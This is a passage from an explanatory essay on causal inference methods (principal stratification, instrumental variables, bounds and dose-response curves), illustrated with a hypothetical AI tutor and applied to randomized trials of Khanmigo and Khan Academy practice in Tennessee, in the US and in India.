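Pooling several offers into one estimate can also mislead when people respond to different offers. If some students respond to reminders and others to small payments, replacing reminders with payments might raise some students' hours and lower others'. *Identifying Causal Effects of Discrete, Ordered and Continuous Treatments using Multiple Instrumental Variables* (2023) shows that two-stage least squares can give negative weights in such cases, so that a benefit to some people lowers the estimate. Reporting each comparison separately at least makes it clear whose hours changed and by how much.

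Researchers can also try to estimate more of the curve from a single offer by making stronger assumptions. *Doubly Robust Identification of Causal Effects of a Continuous Treatment* (2023) assumes that people keep roughly the same rank in hours of use with and without the offer, much as Efron and Feldman did for pills. This gives an effect per hour at each rank. But the control group must also use AI in varying amounts, because if nobody in it has access, everyone is tied at zero hours and there are no ranks to match.

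*Identification and Debiased Learning of Causal Effects with General Instrumental Variables* (2025) goes further and recovers the whole causal curve from a yes-or-no offer, but only under a strong condition. Among people with the same recorded traits, the offer must change the chance of ending up at each dose by the same amount, whatever their unrecorded traits. If the school has no record of motivation, the offer would have to make 20 hours more likely by as much for light users as for keen ones. Only keen users ever choose 20 hours, so the condition fails. To trace the curve without such a condition, the school would have to randomize the hours themselves.

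## Can we know the effect on heavy users in particular?

A head teacher who cannot set students' hours might ask only how much the tutor helped the students who used it a lot. Comparing these heavy users with the whole control group can overstate the effect. In the version of the school where an hour adds 0.2 point for keen users and 0.05 for light users, keen users gain 14 points with the tutor and would have gained 10 without it, so the tutor adds 4 points. The control group gains 7 points on average, so comparing keen users with that group would put the effect at 7. The right comparison is with the keen half of the control group, but we can't identify those students because they had no tutor to use.

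### Grouping people by what they would do

In 2002 the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin set out a general way to define the right comparison. D(1) is the number of hours a student would spend with the tutor if offered it, and D(0) is the number without an offer. Students with the same pair of values belong to the same principal stratum. Keen users have the pair (20, 0) and light users have (5, 0). When use is yes or no, the principal strata are the compliers, always-takers, never-takers and defiers.

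The effect in a stratum is

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D(1) = a, D(0) = b]

where Y(1) and Y(0) now stand for a student's gain with and without the offer, rather than after one hour and no hours. The lecture slides *Principal Stratification* list two properties of these groups: treatment does not change which stratum a person belongs to, and any effect within a stratum is a causal effect. A student has the pair before the lottery, just as they have an age, and the lottery only settles which half of the pair the researcher gets to see. Each stratum therefore makes up about the same share of the offer group and the control group.

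Groups formed by observed use don't have these properties. Rubin, in *Dealing with Multivariate Outcomes in Studies for Causal Effects*, gives the example of an imaginary fertilizer trial:

| | Plants per plot, old fertilizer | Plants per plot, new fertilizer | Yield with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor plots | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Good plots | 3 | 4 | 12 |

The new fertilizer adds a plant to every plot and doesn't change any yields. But an analyst who compares plots with 3 plants is comparing poor plots on the new fertilizer with good plots on the old one, and would wrongly conclude that the new fertilizer lowers the yield by 2. Rubin points out that even R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, recommended an adjustment that gives this answer. An AI company would make the same mistake if it added reminders to an app and then compared people who used the old and new versions for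 equal hours, because people need less motivation to reach, say, 10 hours when they get reminders.

### What a trial reveals about membership

When the control group has no access, the usage logs show which stratum each student in the offer group belongs to, but not each student in the control group. Bornkamp, Rufibach and colleagues (2021), in *Principal Stratum Strategy*, describe the same difficulty in drug trials. Researchers may want to know whether a drug works less well in patients who end up with too little of it in their bodies. They can measure drug levels in patients who take it, but they can't tell which control patients would have had low levels if they had taken it.

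If control students have chatbots of their own, D(0) varies too, and we observe only one of the two values in each student's pair. A student who spends 10 hours with the tutor might have the pair (10, 0), (10, 3) or (10, 10). Whole hours from 0 to 20 give 21 × 21 = 441 possible strata, and unrounded hours give infinitely many. Many researchers therefore reduce the dose to yes or no, as *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Principal Stratification with Continuous Post-Treatment Variables* (2024) notes. This brings back the problem of choosing a cut-off.

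Mattei, Ding and Mealli (2020), in *Assessing causal effects in the presence of treatment switching through principal stratification*, study HIV trials in which doctors may move control patients onto the drug if their health worsens. Even if the drug prolongs every patient's life, comparing patients by the treatment they actually received can make it look useless, because the sickest control patients switch early. Mattei and colleagues instead group patients by when they would switch if assigned to control. Switching can happen at any moment, so the groups form a continuum, and a patient in the treatment group could belong to any of them. The same problem would arise if control students turned to their own chatbots once they fell behind.

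### One equation and two unknowns

The school knows what heavy and light users gained with the tutor, 14 and 4.25 points. Write K and L for what keen and light users would gain without it. The control group's average shows only that

(K + L) ÷ 2 = 7

The tutor's effect is 14 − K points on keen users and 4.25 − L points on light users, and the two effects must average 2.125 points. The true values, K = 10 and L = 4, satisfy this, but so do K = 8 and L = 6, which would mean the tutor helps keen users by 6 points and harms light users by 1.75. A researcher needs a further assumption to choose between these pairs of values.

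Researchers can use an exclusion restriction, which assumes that the effect in some strata is zero. If they assume that 5 hours are too few to matter, the whole average effect belongs to keen users, who make up half the school, so their effect is 2.125 ÷ 0.5 = 4.25 points. That is close to the truth because light users gain little here. But an exclusion restriction cannot divide the effect between two groups that both benefit. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2020), in *Multiply robust estimation of causal effects under principal ignorability*, add that researchers can't assume the restriction when they want to test whether the offer has an effect of its own.

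### Principal scores

Jiang and colleagues instead assume principal ignorability. In the school, this means that students with the same recorded traits would gain the same on average without the tutor, whether they would become heavy or light users with it.

Suppose the school gave everyone a pre-test, and half the students scored high. With the offer, 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers become heavy users. In the control group, high scorers gain 12 points and low scorers gain 2. The researcher then takes four steps:

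1. Use the offer group to estimate each student's chance of heavy use from the pre-test. This chance, 0.8 or 0.2, is the principal score.
2. Give each control student the score that matches their pre-test.
3. Average the control students' gains, using the scores as weights: (0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 10.
4. Subtract the result from heavy users' average gain with the tutor: 14 − 10 = 4.

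Weighting by the chance of light use gives 4 points for light users without the tutor, and so an effect of 0.25. Both answers are right.

These estimates are right because the pre-test captures everything that links use to gains. Suppose instead that gains without the tutor depend only on keenness, so that keen users gain 10 points and light users gain 4, whatever their pre-test scores. High scorers in the control group, of whom 80% are keen, then gain 8.8 points, and low scorers gain 5.2. Using the same four steps, the researcher would estimate that keen users gain 8.08 points without the tutor, which gives an effect of 5.92. The estimated effect for light users would be −1.67. The researcher would report that the tutor harms light users, when it helps them slightly.

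The same data give the right answer under a different assumption. *Identification of Causal Effects Within Principal Strata Using Auxiliary Variables* is part of a line of work that assumes a recorded trait predicts the stratum but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Antonelli, Wu and colleagues (2023) list this assumption as an alternative to principal ignorability in *Principal stratification with continuous treatments and continuous post-treatment variables*. If the pre-test is such a trait, then 0.8K + 0.2L = 8.8 and 0.2K + 0.8L = 5.2, so K = 10 and L = 4.

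The control group's data fit both assumptions equally well. The school could check whether the pre-test predicts gains among heavy users of the tutor. If it doesn't, the second calculation looks more plausible, but this is only a hint, because the check concerns gains with the tutor and both assumptions concern gains without it. Jiang and colleagues' estimator combines models of who gets the offer, who uses the system and what they gain. It works in large samples if any two of the three models are correct, but it can't adjust for motivation that wasn't recorded.

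A school that only needs to decide whom to offer the tutor can use a safer comparison. The offer raises gains by 3.25 points among high scorers and by 1 point among low scorers. The offer was random within each group, so these figures are right whichever assumption holds. They describe likely heavy users rather than actual ones, but the school can identify only the likely ones in advance.

### Mixture models and bounds

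If a researcher has no useful traits on record, the shape of the control group's results may help. Suppose that without the tutor, keen users' gains form a bell curve around 10 points and light users' gains form one around 4. If each curve has an SD of 1, the control data show two clear humps, and the researcher can read off their centres. If the SD is 3 or more, the humps merge, and the estimates depend on the assumption that the gains follow bell curves. Jiang and colleagues warn that these mixture models can be unstable even when the assumed shapes are correct. And when the two groups are equal in size, the researcher can't tell from the humps alone which one belongs to the keen users.

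The most cautious approach is to report every effect that fits the data. Suppose control students' gains are spread evenly from 0 to 14 points, and keen users, who are half the group, gain an average of 14 points with the tutor. Without it, they would have averaged at most 10.5 points, if they were the top half, and at least 3.5, if they were the bottom half. The tutor's effect on them is therefore between 3.5 and 10.5 points. If the researcher assumes that keen users would do at least as well as light users without the tutor, keen users' average without it would be at least 7 points, so the effect is at most 7.

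Park, Lu and Yang (2026), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability*, offer a middle course. They limit how much a person's outcome can reveal about their stratum once their recorded traits are known. In the school, a limit of 2 means that learning a control student's gain can at most double or halve the odds that the student is keen. With no traits on record, their formulas give:

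| Most that the odds can change | Tutor's effect on keen users |
|---|---|
| No change (principal ignorability) | 7 points |
| 2 times | 5.8 to 8.2 |
| 5 times | 4.7 to 9.3 |
| No limit | 3.5 to 10.5 |

Only the last range includes the true effect of 4 points. The odds would have to change by a factor of at least 13 to allow it, because keenness matters so much in this school. *Beyond principal ignorability* (2026) approaches the same problem by assuming that principal ignorability would hold if researchers could adjust for an unrecorded trait, such as motivation.

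Park and colleagues also show that the range narrows as the group of interest becomes a larger share of the people observed. With no limit, the range would be 1.4 points wide if 90% of students were keen, and 13.3 points wide, nearly the whole spread of gains, if only 5% were. When the heaviest users of an AI system are a small minority, we can learn very little about them from a trial of the offer alone.

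Small departures from principal ignorability can also change the conclusions of real studies. Park and colleagues reanalysed an Oregon experiment in which a lottery decided who could apply for Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. They found that modest departures were enough to make the mental health data consistent with no effect among compliers.

### Jin and Rubin's four curves

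The methods so far give one effect for each stratum, at the dose its members would choose. In their reanalysis of the cholestyramine trial, Jin and Rubin tried to estimate a whole dose-response curve for men of the same type. They grouped the men by the proportion of the placebo each would take. This proportion is known only for men in the placebo group, so they had to use a model to estimate it for men on the drug. *Adjusting for Partial Compliance in SMARTs* (2020) reports that Jin and Rubin modelled compliance with beta distributions, which describe quantities between 0 and 1, and assumed that men always take more of a placebo than of the drug.

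Getting a curve also required assuming that, among men who would take the same proportion of placebo, the amount of drug each took was as good as random. This might hold if the differences came only from how badly the drug upset each man's stomach. It would fail if the men who felt worst on the drug also responded to it differently.

Rubin describes the results for men who would take 60%, 89%, 97% and 100% of their placebo. At 60% of the prescribed dose of the drug, the better placebo compliers benefited less. Rubin explains that these men were already doing other things to lower their cholesterol, such as following their diets, so the drug added less. Efron and Feldman could not have found this, because matching by rank ties each level of placebo compliance to a single dose of the drug, which reduces each of the four curves to one point.

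The finding is plausible, but it depends heavily on the statistical model. Later researchers relaxed some of Jin and Rubin's assumptions. *A First Course in Causal Inference* uses the data in an exercise and notes that the problem has no gold-standard solution.

### Methods for graded doses

Zhang and Yang (2024), in *Semiparametric Localized Principal Stratification Analysis with Continuous Strata*, estimate an effect for every pair of doses. In the school, this could be the effect of the offer on students who would spend 15 hours with the tutor if offered it and 5 hours with a free chatbot if not. Earlier methods required a correct model of the full distribution of doses and outcomes. Zhang and Yang avoid this by averaging over a narrow band of similar pairs, but they still need two assumptions.

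One assumption is a copula, a rule for how each person's dose under one assignment relates to their dose under the other. *Identification of Causal Effects Within Principal Strata Using Auxiliary Variables* (2020) points out that Efron and Feldman's matching by rank is the special case in which the ranks agree perfectly. The other assumption is a version of principal ignorability for graded doses. Among control students with the same recorded traits and the same hours on the free chatbot, gains must not depend on how long each would have spent with the tutor. Likewise, among students given the tutor who have the same recorded traits and the same hours with it, gains must not depend on how long each would have spent on the chatbot.

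This second assumption can be more believable when students in the control group use AI themselves. If none of them have any AI, the researcher has to assume that motivation doesn't affect how much students with the same recorded traits use the AI. If they do have chatbots, their hours of use are at least some sign of how motivated they are, and the researcher compares students with the same hours.

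Antonelli and colleagues allow the treatment to vary by degrees. If the school randomly assigned each student a limit from 0 to 20 hours, a stratum would consist of students who would respond in the same way to every possible limit. The researcher could then estimate, for example, how gains change as the limit rises for students whose hours rise steeply with it. This is a causal curve for a fixed group of people, though it shows the effect of the limit rather than of the hours.

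Each student faces only one limit, so we can't directly observe how a student's hours at one limit correlate with their hours at another. Under principal ignorability, Antonelli and colleagues have to assume these correlations, and they advise trying a range of values. They show that one can learn these correlations from the data if principal ignorability fails, but only with assumptions about the form of the relationship between doses and outcomes. When they applied the method to data on the economy, police capacity and arrest rates, varying the correlations changed the results little.

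### A line through true effects

Even if one of these methods estimates the school's two effects exactly, the slope of a line between them overstates what any student gains from an hour. Keen users gain 4 points from 20 hours, or 0.2 point per hour, and light users gain 0.25 point from 5 hours, or 0.05 point per hour. A line joining the two effects, plotted against hours, rises 3.75 points over 15 hours, or 0.25 point per hour.

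| | Effect of 5 hours | Effect of 20 hours | Slope per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen users | 1 | 4 (estimated) | 0.2 |
| Light users | 0.25 (estimated) | 1 | 0.05 |
| Everyone, on average | 0.625 | 2.5 | 0.125 |

Both estimated effects are causal, but the line between them is not a causal dose-response curve because its two ends describe different people. In this school, the estimated effect rises from 4.25 points at 5 hours to 14 at 20, a slope of 0.65 points per hour. Comparing people within strata, like Efron and Feldman's subtraction, removes selection on motivation but not selection on gains, so the line is still twice as steep as the causal curve.

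The line can also be too flat. If heavy users benefit less from each unit, as Jin and Rubin found for the drug, an hour might add 0.05 point for them and 0.2 for light users. Heavy users with 20 hours and light users with 5 would then both gain 1 point from the tutor. The line would be flat, and a reader might conclude that hours beyond the fifth add nothing, although every hour helps every student.

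### Pearl's objection

In *Principal Stratification* (2011), the computer scientist Judea Pearl questioned whether researchers should be estimating effects by stratum. He objected to researchers who let the method replace the question they had started with, and wrote that "frameworks should serve, not alter research questions". He accepted using strata to classify people, to calculate bounds, or to answer a question that is really about a particular stratum.

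A school that is thinking of requiring 20 hours of tutoring wants to know what each student would gain if someone set their hours to 20. Frangakis and Rubin deliberately avoided defining such outcomes in studies that don't directly control the dose. Pearl thought this restriction was unjustified, because a question can be worth asking even if the study didn't control the relevant variable. He also noted that people who comply in a study may not comply outside it, where their incentives differ. Keen users who spend 20 hours with a free tutor might spend 8 if they had to pay for it.

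Dawid and Didelez (2012), in *Imagine a Can Opener*, went further and argued that the analysis is meaningful only in rare cases. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* adds that principal effects apply to an unknown subset of the population and rest partly on assumptions that no real experiment could disprove. For instance, no experiment can show how a student who was offered the tutor would have behaved at that same time without the offer.

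Peter Gilbert, Hudgens and Wolfson, who had used principal strata to study HIV vaccines, partly agreed in their 2011 *Commentary on "Principal Stratification – a Goal or a Tool?" by Judea Pearl*. They conceded that their measure of how well an immune response predicts a vaccine's effect is not of ultimate interest, because it applies to one trial. But they found it useful for choosing which immune responses to measure in early trials. They also argued that some effects within strata are interesting in themselves, such as a vaccine's effects on what happens to people after infection.

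Rubin (2006), in *Rejoinder to Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, had already given a more general defence. The overall effect of offering a treatment depends on the treatment's effect on compliers, how strongly people are encouraged to comply, and any effect of the offer on everyone else. Separating these parts makes it easier to predict the effect elsewhere. Suppose a second school offers the same tutor, but only 20% of its students are keen. The head teacher should expect an average effect of 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1 point, rather than the first school's 2.125 points.

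Pearl is right about the choice of hours, because neither of the school's two effects shows how a different number of hours would affect the same student. Rubin's defence works when people can still choose their own hours and each type behaves much as it did in the trial.

### When the estimate helps with an AI deployment

A company deciding whether to keep paying for its heavy users' access needs to know how access affects those users at the hours they choose, which is a principal effect. A regulator needs the same kind of effect to find out whether a companion chatbot harms heavy users even though it helps people on average. The principal effect does not show whether a time limit would help those heavy users, because that depends on how fewer hours would affect them.

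Forecasts for a new site also need care. *Transportability of Principal Causal Effects* (Clark, Rott and colleagues, 2024) discusses an American programme for heavy users of health care. The trial found no overall effect, but a later analysis found clear effects among patients who were likely to engage with the programme. To apply such results to a new population, Clark and colleagues assume that, in both places, people with the same recorded traits would engage equally often and members of the same stratum would benefit equally. Both assumptions would be doubtful for an AI tutor if teachers at the second school promoted it much harder or the developer had since changed the model.

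Principal strata are hardest to avoid when some people have no outcome to measure. Suppose 100 students get an AI tutor and 100 similar students don't. In each group, 80 would finish the course either way, and the tutor raises their average exam score from 70 to 74. Another 10 finish only if they have the tutor, and they average 40. The finishers with the tutor then average 70.2 and those without it average 70, so the tutor appears to have almost no effect. The 4-point effect on students who would finish either way is still meaningful, and Pearl accepts questions of this kind. Researchers can bound it by removing the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring ninth of the finishers with the tutor.

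A related question about online therapy and similar programmes is how much they help people who would complete them. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* warns that it can be hard to say what counts as completing an internet programme. A companion chatbot has no final session, so researchers would have to define heavy use before they look at the results.

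Bornkamp and colleagues mention that a trial period before the lottery would let researchers observe membership more directly, and drug regulators also suggest this. The school could give everyone the tutor for two weeks, record their hours, and then decide by lottery who keeps it. The researcher could then compare early heavy users who keep the tutor with those who lose it, without assuming principal ignorability. But early use may partly reflect curiosity and poorly predict use over a term, and students who lose the tutor will keep whatever they have already learned from it.

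## What produced the gains in the Khanmigo school trial?

In the school example, the offer changed only the number of hours students spent with the tutor. A real school that adopts an AI tutor usually also gets new exercises, a new way of matching work to students and a new routine. A randomized trial can then show that the whole package works without showing which part mattered.

Oreopoulos and Low ran what they believe is the largest and longest trial of AI tutoring in public schools. They tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor that Khan Academy released in 2023, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. Khanmigo appears as a chat window next to Khan Academy's exercises. It gives hints and asks questions instead of giving answers.

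### What the lottery compared

The students in the trial were behind in mathematics and attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes in small groups. In each school, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. Each grade in each school was one cluster, which gave 28 clusters with the programme and 25 without. Everyone in a cluster had the same assignment, so the precision of the results depends more on the 53 clusters than on the thousands of students in them.

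Control classes continued their usual remedial work. Four schools used no learning software for this, four used only software, and ten used a mixture. The most common program was Waggle, which adapts exercises to the student but has no chatbot. Attendance was 94% in both groups, so the programme changed what students did in the sessions, not how often they came. Each hour of Khan Academy practice in this trial therefore replaced an hour of other remedial work, often on a rival program.

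Students in the treated grades averaged 30 minutes of Khan Academy practice a week, and control students did almost none. The treated students mastered about three skills a week on the platform and had 1.7 chats with Khanmigo.

### Students who left the remedial classes

By the last term, 40% of the students in the analysis were no longer in remedial classes, but Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the sample in both groups. Students leave these classes when they score well enough, so if the programme works, it will cause some students to leave.

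Suppose three students in each group would score 52, 56 and 58 without the programme, the programme adds 3 points for everyone, and any student who reaches 60 leaves. The third treated student reaches 61 and leaves, and the other two average 57. All three control students stay and average 55.3. Comparing only those who stayed gives an effect of 1.7 points instead of 3.

The Tennessee data contain signs of this. In the full sample, treated students started each term 0.044 SD behind control students in mathematics, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Among students still in remedial classes, the gap was 0.088 SD, which chance would rarely produce. Adjusting for starting scores would not fully fix the comparison, because the students who left remedial classes had probably also responded best to the programme.

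The bias may have been small. Assignment had no detectable effect on how many students left, and the average effect per term is almost the same with the leavers (0.040 SD) as without them (0.039 SD). Keeping them still seems right because it preserves the randomized comparison, but it lowers the intention-to-treat effect (ITT), since many assigned students were no longer receiving the intervention.

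### One result in five units

In the second year, assigned students gained 0.084 SD more than control students on MAP, a standardized test that the district gives three times a year. Oreopoulos and Low also divide this effect by several measures of what assignment changed:

| Effect per | Rise due to assignment | Estimate, year two |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned student | | 0.084 SD |
| Participating student | 59 percentage points | 0.142 SD |
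| Hour of practice over the year | 10.6 hours | 0.0079 SD |
| Skill mastered each week | 2.9 skills | 0.029 SD |
| Chat each week | 1.7 chats | 0.048 SD |

All five estimates come from one difference between treated and control grades, divided by different numbers, so they don't support each other. If the 0.084 SD estimate was partly luck, the others were too. Each is about twice its standard error, because dividing changes the effect and its standard error in the same proportion. The 95% confidence intervals all start just above zero and run to about 0.17 SD for assigned students, 0.28 SD for participants, and 0.016 SD for an hour.

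The later rows require more assumptions. The 0.142 estimate is right only if students stop benefiting when they leave the remedial classes, and it is too high if they keep some of the benefit. This estimate is also easy to misread. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, describes it in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* as a comparison of students who stayed all year, but that comparison would have brought back the selection that Oreopoulos and Low avoided. The effect per hour requires the stronger assumption that assignment raised scores only through hours of practice.

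### How much of the gain came from the tutor?

Assignment raised practice and chats together, and it may have changed other things too. If the effects simply add up,

ITT = (effect of an hour × extra hours) + (effect of a weekly chat × extra weekly chats) + everything else

The trial estimates the ITT and the extra hours of practice and extra chats, but not the separate effects of practice and chats. Dividing the ITT by the extra hours assumes that chats and everything else had no effect, while dividing it by the extra chats assumes that practice had none. If the assumption is wrong, the exclusion restriction fails.

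With both years combined, dividing the gain by the number of weekly chats gives 0.040 SD for each additional chat per week. Oreopoulos and Low find this hard to believe as the effect of a single conversation. It is less absurd as the effect of one more conversation every week, but still implausible. Treated students practised about 31 minutes for every 1.75 chats, so using this figure means crediting each chat with everything a student learned in about 18 minutes of practice. Students typically sent about four messages per chat.

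The last term in the equation can also be large and negative. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, discusses a trial with 2,379 undergraduates in which access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and participation on the course's online platform by 0.90 SD. If students with access neglected other coursework, even when they hardly used the tutor, dividing the fall in grades by hours of tutoring would count the effect of that neglect as an effect of the conversations.

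Oreopoulos and Low argue that practice probably explains most of the gain in Tennessee, because the effect per hour resembles what Eames and colleagues found for Khan Academy without AI. At the average rate Eames and colleagues found, 0.0047 SD per hour, the extra 10.6 hours would account for 0.050 of the 0.084 SD gain, leaving 0.034 SD for Khanmigo and everything else. At the 0.0086 SD per hour they found in efficient classrooms, practice would account for 0.091 SD, slightly more than the whole gain.

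Oreopoulos and Low favour the second reading, because supervised sessions could make practice unusually efficient. But Eames and colleagues also found lower returns for weaker students, and every student in this trial was behind. A supporter of Khanmigo could say that the tutor made up the difference. We can't tell from the test scores which explanation is right, because the standard error of the ITT is 0.041 SD, larger than the amount left over at the lower rate.

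The trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, and Oreopoulos and Low say that they cannot isolate the tutor's contribution. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reports that the tutor "didn't add anything". That may be true, but the trial did not test it. Oreopoulos (2026) explains in the trial's registry entry, *AI-Powered Tutoring*, that the plan was to give Khanmigo to all treated students so that the trial had the best chance of detecting an effect of the full programme. A third group using Khan Academy alone would have isolated the tutor's contribution, but it would have left fewer students in each group. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) report a randomized comparison of software with and without an AI tutor, in the same district but on a different platform.

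### Chats among treated students

Another approach is to test whether treated students who chatted more also learned more. Among treated students with the same starting score, each additional weekly chat was associated with an end-of-term score 0.006 SD higher. When Oreopoulos and Low also controlled for the number of skills a student mastered each week, the figure fell to −0.001 SD. Each additional skill mastered per week was associated with a score 0.015 SD higher.

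We would see this result whether chats were useless or worked by helping students master skills. Suppose one more chat a week leads a student to master half a skill more a week, and each skill adds 0.015 SD, so the extra chat adds 0.0075 SD. A regression that holds mastery fixed compares students who mastered the same number of skills, so its coefficient on chats would not include this gain. The coefficient on minutes of practice in the published regression is 0.000, possibly for the same reason, and nobody concludes from it that practice was useless.

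Holding mastery fixed can make a helpful tutor look harmful, much as holding coding time fixed can make Copilot look harmful. If two students master the same number of skills, the one who needed Khanmigo's help was probably struggling more. The coefficient for mastery doesn't measure a causal effect either, since fast learners master more skills. Oreopoulos and Low present all these results as descriptive.

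### What students wrote to Khanmigo

The message records are more informative. Oreopoulos and Low matched second-year messages to exercises for 563 treated students. Of these students, 96% wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised. Khanmigo should be most useful after a mistake, but the median student used it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made one.

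| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Short answers to Khanmigo's own questions | 39.4% |
| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, such as "idk" or asking for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

The first row is ambiguous because Khanmigo asks questions, and a student who replies "48" may be making no effort or may be doing what the tutor intended. Still, students averaged about 168 messages each over the year, and only about 24 of these contained a question or some reasoning.

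These records limit how much of the gain the tutor can plausibly have produced. Students averaged about 17 sessions in which they made a mistake and wrote to Khanmigo, usually sending about three messages. If those conversations produced half of the second year's 0.084 SD gain and 10.6 hours of practice produced the other half, each conversation contributed about as much as 38 minutes of practice. A conversation that clears up an old misunderstanding might do that much, but it is hard to believe that the average one did.

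The limit is a judgement about plausibility, not an estimate. The records measure how much of the tutor students received. They don't directly measure how much a message helped, or show what the tutor could achieve if students used it more. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by default, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote, so increasing use may take more than removing a click.

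### Uneven terms and a weak second year

If practice produced the gains and every hour were equally useful, terms with more practice should show larger effects. The pattern is looser than that:

| Term | Practice per assigned student | Chats per week | Effect | Effect per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025 | 3.9 hours | 1.6 | 0.005 SD | 0.001 |
| Spring 2025 | 2.7 hours | 1.2 | 0.038 SD | 0.014 |
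| Fall 2025 | 1.6 hours | 2.3 | 0.013 SD | 0.008 |
| Winter 2026 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 | 0.021 SD | 0.004 |
| Spring 2026 | 4.8 hours | 1.5 | 0.074 SD | 0.015 |

The last two terms had the same amount of practice, but the effect in the final term was three and a half times as large. The term with the most chats had one of the smallest effects. This pattern doesn't support a steady gain per unit of practice, but it doesn't refute one either, because each term's effect has a standard error of about 0.03 SD and chance could produce all the differences. Oreopoulos and Low write that effects track practice across the two years, with 0.020 SD in the first and 0.084 SD in the second, but they note that this difference could also easily be due to chance.

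A more serious problem for a fixed effect per hour comes from students who were in the trial for both years. The lottery assigned grades, not students, so a student could move from a control grade into a treated one or the reverse. Oreopoulos and Low compared growth during the second year, starting from each student's score that autumn:

| Assigned to the programme in | Extra growth in year two, compared with students never assigned |
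|---|---|
| Year one only | 0.058 SD |
| Year two only | 0.219 SD |
| Both years | 0.093 SD |

If the effects of the two years added up, students assigned in both would have grown by 0.277 SD more. The shortfall of 0.184 SD has a standard error of 0.072, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Being assigned in the second year added 0.219 SD for newcomers but only 0.035 SD for students who had already had a year of the programme.

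Students may have gained less from a program they already knew, or the easiest gains may have come first. Selection could also be responsible, because students who did well in the first year tended to leave remedial classes. The analysis covers only 1,030 students, and the newcomers' 0.219 SD calls for caution because it is far above the 0.084 for the whole second-year sample. Oreopoulos and Low treat the result as exploratory. If it is right, a school can't forecast the benefit of a third year by multiplying hours by 0.0079.

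### Raising use without raising scores

If too little use is the problem, schools could pay people to encourage more. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, tested this in two American school districts with an AI platform that teaches reading. Some elementary school students used the platform alone, and others used it in small groups with a human tutor who kept them engaged but didn't teach reading. The tutors were after-school programme staff in one district and middle school students in the other.

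The control students were supposed to have two 30-minute sessions a week. They averaged 2.2 minutes a week in the first district and 5.2 in the second, and nearly half never used the platform. Human tutors added 1.0 minutes a week in the first district and 4.4 in the second, or about 22 and 98 minutes over the whole study. Reading scores were lower with a tutor, by 0.052 SD (standard error 0.086) in the first district and 0.129 SD (standard error 0.143) in the second, but neither difference was statistically significant.

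These results are good evidence that such tutors didn't produce a large benefit in these schools, but very weak evidence about the platform. Even at 0.02 SD per hour, more than twice the Tennessee rate, the extra practice would have raised scores by about 0.007 SD in the first district and 0.03 SD in the second. Neither trial, with 174 and 181 students, was large enough to detect gains that small.

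The tutors also changed more than the time students spent on the platform. Their sessions set aside 10 minutes for a check-in, 15 for the platform and a few for reflection, while control students were supposed to spend the full half hour on the platform. A tutor's attention might make a child keener on reading in general, and the check-ins might take time from something useful. Either effect would violate the exclusion restriction, no matter how many hours of platform use the tutors added.

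### Supervised practice in India

A trial in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh raised use far more. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, studied government boarding schools that all had Khan Academy but no AI tutor. In an earlier year, when teachers received training and encouragement, only 44% of registered students used it at all. The researchers then gave a random group of schools a supervisor whose only job was to make sure students practiced.

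Over 31 weeks, students in supervised schools averaged 47.4 minutes of Khan Academy a week, compared with 7.2 in control schools. Their mathematics scores rose by 0.440 SD more. The difference in use comes to 1,248 minutes, or 20.8 hours, so

0.440 ÷ 20.8 = 0.021 SD per hour

| Trial | Extra hours of use | ITT | Effect per hour (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson and colleagues, first district | 0.4 | −0.052 SD | −0.14 (0.23) |
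| Robinson and colleagues, second district | 1.6 | −0.129 SD | −0.08 (0.09) |
| Oreopoulos and Low, year two | 10.6 | 0.084 SD | 0.008 (0.004) |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues, India | 20.8 | 0.440 SD | 0.021 (0.005) |

In the first two rows, assignment was such a weak instrument that the estimates are almost uninformative. The last two estimates are precise enough to compare, and an hour in India appears to have produced nearly three times the benefit of an hour in Tennessee. The trials differ in several other ways, so we can't conclude from this that benefits accelerate with more hours.

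Besides adding practice time, the supervisors in India fixed technical problems, stopped students from switching to games, chose units that matched recent lessons, and spent about six weeks on gaps in basic skills. Students could win medals and earphones for practising every week. Treated students also mastered about one more skill per hour of practice than control students. The 0.021 SD is therefore the effect of the whole intervention divided by the added hours of practice.

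Better supervision also inflates the figure if it improves practice that students would have done anyway. Control students practised for 3.7 hours without a supervisor, and treated students would presumably have done about the same without the intervention. Any benefit from supervising those hours counts towards the 0.440 SD, but the hours don't count towards the 20.8. For example, if an unsupervised hour adds 0.005 SD, a supervised hour needs to add only 0.019 SD to produce the whole result.

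**What the practice replaced** probably matters too, because an hour of mathematics should help more when students would otherwise have done none. About two-fifths of the extra practice in India took place outside school hours, so it added to students' study time. In Tennessee, almost all of the extra practice replaced small-group remedial teaching or other software.

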